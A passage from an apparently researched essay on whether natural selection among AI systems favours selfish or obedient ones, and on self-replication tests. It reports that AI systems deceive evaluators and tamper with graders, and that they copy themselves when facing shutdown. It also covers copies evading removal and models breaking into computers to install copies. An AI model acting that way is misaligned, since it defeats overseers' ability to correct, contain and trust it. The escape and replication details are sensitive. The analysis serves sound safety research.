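Lo and Zhao's agents also never get better at improving themselves. The learning rate, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator's target all stay fixed across generations. Their model therefore leaves out the feedback that people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems get better at building AI systems as they improve. Harris's tree allows for this feedback, since each program can have its own way of designing successors, but Harris's theorems don't establish whether it would happen or how quickly.

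### How much of the design work AI systems do now

AI systems already do a large share of the work of building new ones, according to the companies that make them, but people still direct it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of this work in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

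By this self-reported measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, so the model's errors about its own role could affect the result.

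The share of work that AI systems do doesn't measure how much they speed it up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But more code does not mean proportionally faster progress, and The Decoder reported that human review of the code had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's own estimates of the overall speed-up are much lower. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, it gave a figure of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

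The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

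METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Staff had said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't speed up the whole company's progress by the same amount.

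The estimate of a doubling is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

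METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Successor design at Anthropic is therefore still a joint product of people and AI systems, whereas in Harris's model the programs alone determine what they design. METR measured how quickly models became more capable, not whether models that were better at designing successors produced more of them, so faster progress is not evidence of selection either. A company that uses each new model to help build the next one, and then retires it, is much like Harris's single line of programs, where fitness can rise or fall but selection has no effect. Selection can act only where several candidates compete for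 computing power or customers, and for now people largely decide which of them continue.

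## Does human choice among AI systems count as natural selection?

Human choice among AI systems counts as natural selection under Lewontin's definition if the systems differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and people copy some kinds more than others. The definition doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, so it covers selection by dog breeders as well as by drought. Researchers disagree about which traits will spread. Some expect selection to favour AI systems that promote their own spread at human expense. Others expect it to favour obedient systems, because the people choosing want obedience.

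### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks therefore concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building agents that are not.

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Many useful products would meet this broad definition, so the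 spread of "selfish" systems would not by itself show that people were losing control.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's conditions. Companies, armies and individuals will want different agents, which provides variation. Developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and data, which provides heredity. Some systems will also spread more than others. A system may spread because it is useful, because it only seems useful, or because it is so entangled in daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off.

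Competition then limits what developers can choose. In one of Hendrycks's hypothetical cases, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents tends to perform better because it has more options, so companies with the stricter rule lose business. Hendrycks also cites Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later switched to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, which customers notice more directly.

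For the second premise, Hendrycks relies on biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out to a gene for killing them. Animals do also help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would protect people:

- Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
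- Kin selection favours helping relatives. By Hamilton's rule, a costly act of help spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, and AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to us.
- Selection between groups favours cooperation within a group, but groups made up only of AI systems might outcompete mixed ones.

More intelligent AI systems might become more moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

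The argument depends on competition, which Hendrycks accepts could be prevented by unprecedented coordination between companies and countries. It is also made almost entirely in words, not mathematics. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who warned of catastrophe from AI for a mathematical model of how it would happen. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that selection is not confined to biology, but the equation doesn't determine whether selfish systems will leave more copies than obedient ones.

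### Domesticated and feral populations

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully members are reproduced, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on a member's own traits rather than luck. Bacteria competing in a dish are a typical Darwinian population. Empires are a marginal case, because some grow at the expense of others but they do not clearly reproduce.

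AI systems differ from typical cases of natural selection because developers borrow techniques across lineages and redesign systems in large steps. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on foresight, which can guide both how variants are made and which ones are kept. They consider its role in selection more important, because selection determines which traits spread even when the variants are random.

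Their main analogy is the domestication of animals. They call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it regains that control. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for these dogs, yet selection has made them less selfish.

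Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but takes the prediction of selfishness from wild populations, which have no breeder. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it does affect what selection produces.

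A defender of Hendrycks could say that the genes of cocker spaniels are selfish too, because they make the dogs cute and so manipulate people into breeding more of them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this description isn't wrong but explains nothing, since we already know why people breed cute dogs.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They add that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, so selection among them need not be blind. But planning would not end selection, because systems with different plans could still leave different numbers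 of successors.

### Applying the Price equation

The Price equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Give each obedient system the trait value $z = 1$ and every other system $z = 0$, so that the average of $z$ is the share of obedient systems. Suppose that the two types start with equal shares, and that buyers' choices give obedient systems a fitness of 1.2 and the others 1.0. Mean fitness is 1.1, and the selection term is

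$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f}=\frac{0.5\times1.2-1.1\times0.5}{1.1}\approx0.045.$$

The obedient share rises from 50% to about 55% after one generation and about 86% after ten. If the fitnesses are reversed, it falls to about 45% and then about 14%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they do not determine whether selection favours obedience, which depends on what buyers and developers reward.

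The transmission term matters too. Suppose buyers still prefer obedient systems, but one in ten of those systems' successors turns out disobedient because developers changed something else. The obedient share then falls slightly, to 49%. If developers instead retrain one in ten of the disobedient systems' successors to obey, the share rises to 59%. Some of the obedience of today's AI systems may therefore come from training each new version rather than from obedient lineages outcompeting others.

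Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow from Lewontin's conditions. But their expectation that AI systems will be obedient holds only if people recognise disobedience, care enough about it to reject the system, and keep control of copying. The next round of the debate was largely about whether people can do these things.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Evolvable AI means AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises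 from an open environment.

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three researchers accept that evolvable AI is less likely to be catastrophic while people control it as a breeder would. They worry about people losing that control and about how fast AI systems could then evolve. A language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, and find code that provides them, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers recommended keeping the reproduction of AI systems under absolute, centralised human control.

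In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral".

Müller, Steels, Szathmáry and Boudry all treat Tierra as an example of an ecosystem scenario, though a confined one. They disagree about newer methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that methods like this were "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied that an agent's chance of leaving successors depends largely on how it does on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems that people chose. By the three researchers'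 own definitions, this is a breeder scenario, because people still set the test that variants have to pass, even though the machine does much of the work of producing them.

### Many independent selectors

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, an online platform may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and hostile users may select for the ability to attack.

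Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme, and often without meaning to. He also argued that if the breeders have different aims, AI systems are less likely to all become selfish in the same way. If criminals select harmful systems, the harm in his view comes from the criminals' intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that design them to be addictive.

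This answer explains who would be responsible, but it doesn't make the outcome less harmful. A minority of buyers can also reverse the direction of selection. Suppose buyers who account for four-fifths of demand give obedient systems a fitness of 1.2 and disobedient ones 1.0, while the remaining buyers give obedient systems 1.0 and disobedient ones 2.0. Weighted by demand, obedient systems have a fitness of 1.16 and disobedient ones 1.20, so disobedience spreads although most buyers prefer obedience. If the two groups of buyers use separate populations of AI systems, each gets the kind it wants, as with dog breeds. Boudry's point about diversity therefore works best where the markets are separate.

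### Selection for cognitive ability

The second objection is that people will select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets humans control them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that farmers, by contrast, select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal.

The contrast is overstated, because breeders have also selected dogs for tameness. Boudry's main reply was that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. On this view, a desire for self-preservation has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

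Chess programs are a poor comparison for AI agents. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves described a chess program as having a narrow goal and no idea of what it is or how people trained it. They also noted that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. Unlike a chess program, an agent with access to a browser and a bank account can act outside a game. Chess programs are evidence that skill does not automatically bring a wish to dominate, but not that broadly capable agents will stay easy to control.

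In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. With such a trade-off, selection for one trait can reduce the other even if buyers like both. Suppose that buyers give obedient systems a fitness of 1.2 and others 1.0, and that high capability adds 0.4. If only a quarter of the obedient systems are highly capable but all of the disobedient ones are, average fitness is 1.3 for the obedient systems and 1.4 for the disobedient ones. The obedient share then falls from 50% to 48% in one round of selection. If high capability were equally common in both groups, the obedient share would rise. The outcome depends on the size of the trade-off, which neither side measured.

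Müller and colleagues also argued that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that this was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing of genetics. But this weakness matters more for widely copied software. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over a million uses, the system would fail about 100 times.

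### Deception

An AI system that understands how people select it might hide traits they would reject. In their original paper, Boudry and Friederich found this objection close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They argued that deception could evolve only if systems became slightly more deceptive over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

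Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that AI models already show deceptive abilities and still have hidden triggers after ordinary safety training. Boudry replied in the letter's longer version that language models imitate human writing, so they produce deceptive text in situations where a human character would deceive. He added that deception probably lowers fitness, because companies retrain models that show it.

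Müller and colleagues replied that an agent that can deceive people can gain leverage over them, whether its deception evolved or came from training, and might use that leverage to copy itself with variations. Boudry responded that language models only appear to deceive, because they have no interests of their own. A moth's misleading wing pattern serves its genes, which spread if the pattern works. Boudry claimed that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

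That claim is too strong. If a developer releases whichever version scores best on a safety test, and one version scores well by misleading the evaluators, the deception affects which version people copy. The version doesn't have to intend to deceive, just as the moth doesn't. Harris's model, in which deceiving the evaluators adds to a program's fitness, describes this process.

Whether selection favours deception depends on how often people catch it. Suppose an honest system has a fitness of 1, and a deceptive one has a fitness of 1.2 if it escapes detection and 0 if it does not. If people detect deception with probability $q$, the deceptive system's average fitness is $1.2(1-q)$, which exceeds 1 only if $q$ is below 1/6. If undetected deception instead doubles fitness, selection favours it as long as people catch less than half of it. Retraining therefore supports Boudry's side of the argument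 only to the extent that companies can detect deception.

Some evidence suggests that pressure can lead AI models to conceal misbehaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The paper also mentions a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Neither case shows deceptive lineages outcompeting honest ones over many generations, which is the evidence Boudry asks for.

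### Imperfect containment

If AI systems escaped human control, attempts to remove them would favour those hardest to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compared this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive to multiply.

Suppose a feral population contains a million ordinary copies and ten that are good at evading removal. Each round of removal eliminates 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next round.

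| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 | 100,050 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 10,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 100 | 6,250 | 6,350 |

The removal seems to work for three rounds, but then the population grows again, now made up almost entirely of evasive copies. If there had been no evasive copies at the start and no new variation, the same measures would have eliminated the population. Acting early helps because a small population is less likely to contain an evasive copy.

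Boudry accepts this argument and thinks feral AI systems will probably appear eventually, by accident or through malice. But he expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and obedient AI systems could help hunt feral ones. He makes an exception for a system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

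The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring. A parasite that needs its host usually does badly if it destroys the host population, but an AI system might come to need computers and electricity without needing people. A reader of Boudry's essay saw another reason for optimism in feral dogs, which are still much friendlier than wolves because they inherit traits that people selected. AI systems that escaped might likewise keep the traits they were trained to have at first, though selection outside human control could then change them.

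The remaining dispute is about urgency. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also note that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. They think such copying could lead to an ecosystem scenario, though they don't regard it as a product of evolution. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, the most direct measure against an ecosystem scenario.

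### When selection favours helping humans

Lo and Zhao offer the kind of model that Cowen asked for, though it starts from assumed values. They use it to ask when selection among AI systems would favour behaviour that benefits humans, if humans in turn affect how many copies the systems leave.

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Instances in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. In a normal generation, an instance can use all its resources to make more instances, or it can give up a fraction $c$ of them to help humans. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour aligned and the other self-directed. With probability $p$, a shock occurs in a generation, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown, and humans restore some of the affected instances.

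Suppose first that humans restore only aligned instances, and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. A fully self-directed lineage then dies out at the first shock. If a fraction $f$ of a lineage's instances are aligned, each instance leaves $m$ offspring in normal times before the cost of helping, and restoration provides $h_H$ offspring, the long-run growth rate is

$$G(f)=p\ln(f h_H)+(1-p)\ln[m(1-cf)].$$

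Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/f=(1-p)c/(1-cf)$, so $f=p/c$. If shocks hit 2% of generations and helping uses 5% of an instance's resources, selection favours a lineage in which 40% of instances are aligned. Helping humans works like insurance, because it uses a small share of resources in normal times and brings a large benefit after a shock.

In practice, humans would make mistakes and AI systems might recover on their own. Let $s$ be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance, and $1-s$ the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let $r = 2s-1$ be the difference between the two, and $h_A$ the offspring that an instance leaves after a shock without human help. The favoured share is then

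$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}-(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The following results use the same $p$ and $c$ as before.

| Accuracy of restoration ($s$) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration ($h_A/h_H$) | Favoured share of aligned instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 0 | 35% |
| 80% | 0 | 7% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
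| 100% | 50% | 0% |

Selection favours no alignment at all when accuracy is below about 78%, even if AI systems depend completely on humans for recovery. This is because a prosperous human population benefits every lineage, including those that contribute nothing, so a helpful lineage gains an advantage only if humans single it out.

Rewards in normal times can do more than restoration can. If humans reward the instances they choose to support with a fraction $B$ of normal output, selection favours full alignment whenever $rB \ge c$. With 90% accuracy and a 5% cost, a reward of 6.25% is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. Hendrycks was right that humans and AI systems aren't kin, but in this model people can compensate for the lack of kinship by targeting rewards accurately.

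Alignment may not last. Lineages could put resources into restoring themselves, which would remove their reason to help. A growing AI population could also spread a limited supply of human help too thinly. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone enjoys the benefits, so people who leave the checking to others do better, and too few may continue to do it.

Even lasting alignment may not be enough to protect humans. In the model, aligned instances increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it. If each instance has an equally large effect, an AI population that is 40% aligned harms humans overall, and the harm grows as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. But if AI systems can't recover without humans, they decline when humans do, so they can't drive the human population to zero.

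Strict control doesn't solve the problem either. When evaluation is imperfect, weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones can make evasion or apparent compliance more rewarding than real compliance. Alignment that depends on restrictions also erodes after people lift them, unless human rewards still favour it.

These results are conditional, and turning them into forecasts would require measuring $c$, $s$ and $h_A$ for real AI systems, which nobody has done. The 40% in the example also depends on what counts as a generation. The insurance effect relies on instances in a lineage acting independently, but copies of one model may tend to behave alike. If all of them always acted together, selection would generally favour lineages that were either fully aligned or fully self-directed.

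### Evolvability thresholds

Regulators would also need a way to tell when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, responded to the PNAS paper by proposing an "evolvability risk assessment". It would check an AI system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or create new instances without human help.
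- Its prompts, memories, code or other components persist in later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Benchmarks, engagement, market success or evasion of controls create selection pressure.
- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. A test of the original model would miss these changes. They therefore want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, add-ons to the weights, merged models and other components. Under their proposal, agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Developers would also have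 to run shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions before release.

Most of these requirements are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or selection would be too much. Many ordinary products already have several of the five properties, since developers fine-tune models and customers favour some over others. Autonomous copying most clearly separates the two scenarios. Lineage records could help with the other properties. If they listed each variant's traits and number of successors, an auditor could calculate the covariance in the Price equation and see whether obedient or evasive variants had more successors.

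## Can AI systems reproduce without human help?

In tests since 2025, AI systems have installed working copies of AI models on other computers without any help along the way. But researchers told them to do it and supplied most of what they needed. The published tests do not show a population of AI systems growing by itself in the outside world. That would take three abilities, and evolution would take one more:

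- copying the files that make up the system
- obtaining a computer that can run the copy
- keeping that computer, by paying for it or because nobody removes the copy
- passing on heritable differences that affect how many copies follow

### The growth condition

A population of self-copying systems grows only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down. If $R$ is the average number of successors and the population starts with $N_0$ copies, its expected size after $t$ generations is

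$$N_t = N_0\,R^t.$$

With an $R$ of 1.2, 10 copies become about 383 on average after 20 generations. With an $R$ of 0.8, the average falls to about 0.1, so the population has probably died out. Growth isn't certain even when $R$ is above 1. If each copy's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, a lineage that starts with one copy dies out about 69% of the time, though ten separate lineages all die out only about 2% of the time.

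If a copy makes $k$ attempts to reproduce before someone shuts it down, and each succeeds with probability $p$, it produces $R = kp$ new copies on average. For its population to grow, a system that succeeds in 33% of attempts needs just over three attempts per copy, and one that succeeds in 6% needs about 17. Tests of self-replication measure $p$ but provide little information about $k$, which depends on how quickly people would find and remove the copies.

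### Tests in 2025

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) reports on 32 AI systems built on downloadable models. Each system had ten attempts to set up a running copy of itself, including its weights and agent program, on a second virtual computer. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded seven times. A system using Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

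The systems had to plan the steps themselves and install some missing software. However, Pan and colleagues gave them the login details for a service that provided the second computer, with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. The files to be copied included scripts for starting the model. The test therefore mostly covered copying and installation, since the systems did not have to find a computer or keep it.

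Pan and colleagues also described a system that copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. They had asked it to keep operating through an upgrade, and had shown it a file explaining that the upgrade would permanently shut down the old version. Making a copy was one way to do what they had asked, so the case is weak evidence of a spontaneous tendency to reproduce, though Müller and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting.

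RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines the parts of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the system that holds them, running copies on other computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

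Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the strongest result. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts at a task meets it.

UK AISI ran the tasks in a sealed environment and, where possible, used simulated payment companies and cloud providers. Failing an essential task is good evidence that a model can't replicate, but passing each task separately doesn't show that it can do them all in sequence. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

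### Tests in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They instructed each model to break into a second computer and install a working model and agent program there. Some models refused. The researchers excluded those runs from their success rates, but the last column below counts them as failures.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
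|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore didn't reproduce, despite its 81% success rate. Any further copying would depend on the Qwen model it had installed, which succeeded far less often.

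Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Over three generations, with different weaknesses to exploit, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19%, 9% and 6% of the time. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three generations. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread from a rented computer in Canada to computers in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The researchers stopped it after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

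The researchers had planted one simple weakness in every target. The targets had no other defences, and each had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. The researchers had also arranged for each copy to find the next target at the same address. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to search for suitable machines, and most machines couldn't run such a model.

Size is another obstacle. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself.

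AI systems' success rates at self-replication have risen quickly, while some companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards and later dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes a prototype AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer over a network. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and copied itself in about 88% of cases. Multiplying the three gives about 37% for the whole sequence. The researchers had supplied helper tools for the copying step, so the 88% would probably be lower without them.

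### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small AI models might be months away from replicating across poorly secured household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process.

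The warning drew on several experiments. In one, 15 cheap TV boxes together ran Google's Gemma 4 26B, which was too large for any single box, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In another experiment, a model with nine billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

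GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight test devices in four of five runs, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), but the researchers had left out the break-in and simulated the devices in software. According to Freedom Bunker, no TV box could hold GLM-5.2, so it worked from its own server and put a small Llama model on each device. As with Claude Opus 4.6, the model doing the work did not copy itself. Anthropic described its result as an "upper bound on real-world success".

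Anthropic extrapolates that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and it thinks small models that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon afterwards. The company has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real household devices, and its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

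Such a replicator would also be slow. Centrum.cz reports that a smaller model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. Suppose each successor takes 40 hours and every attempt succeeds. A copy that lasts 48 hours before removal then leaves 1.2 successors, and one that lasts 32 hours leaves 0.8. Anthropic stresses that nobody could shut the network down from one central point, but in this example defenders could make it shrink by cutting the average copy's life by a third.

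Internet providers isolated infected networks and cleared 92% of Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), in 14 days, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. At a steady rate, this means halving the number of infected devices about every 3.8 days. Removal at that rate would slowly shrink an AI botnet that otherwise doubled every four days, but one that doubled every two days would keep growing. Anthropic's researchers also expect AI botnets to adapt to defences, which would slow removal.

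Even a very large botnet would have little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected about two million devices, could hold around 133,000 copies of a model. The botnet's total computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

### Keeping a computer

An AI system could also rent a computer. Its copies would then have less reason to hide, but they would need money. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents can survive once they earn more than they spend, and will then replicate and evolve. But replicating takes more money than surviving. Suppose an agent earns $12 a day, pays $10 in rent and needs $100 to start a successor. It can afford one every 50 days, so agents must last more than 50 days on average for the population to grow. Copies that compete for the same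 customers would also reduce each other's earnings, and growth would stop when income only covered rent.

None of the tests described here required copies to cover their running costs with income from real customers. Anthropic is unsure which route replication might take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the company as suggesting a slow network of insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres, or a model that tricks people into giving it computing credits.

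Some agents are much easier to copy than a model. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that small text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, define OpenClaw and similar agents. The Qwen file of 144 gigabytes is almost three million times as large. But the text does nothing without a model to run it. If the agent uses a company's model over the internet, it depends on a service that humans control, and the company can cut off every copy it identifies.

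### Computer viruses

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades without human help at each step. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues explain that older worms such as WannaCry relied on weaknesses chosen in advance, so fixing those weaknesses could stop them. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, tried default passwords and could enter only the limited range of devices its creators had prepared for.

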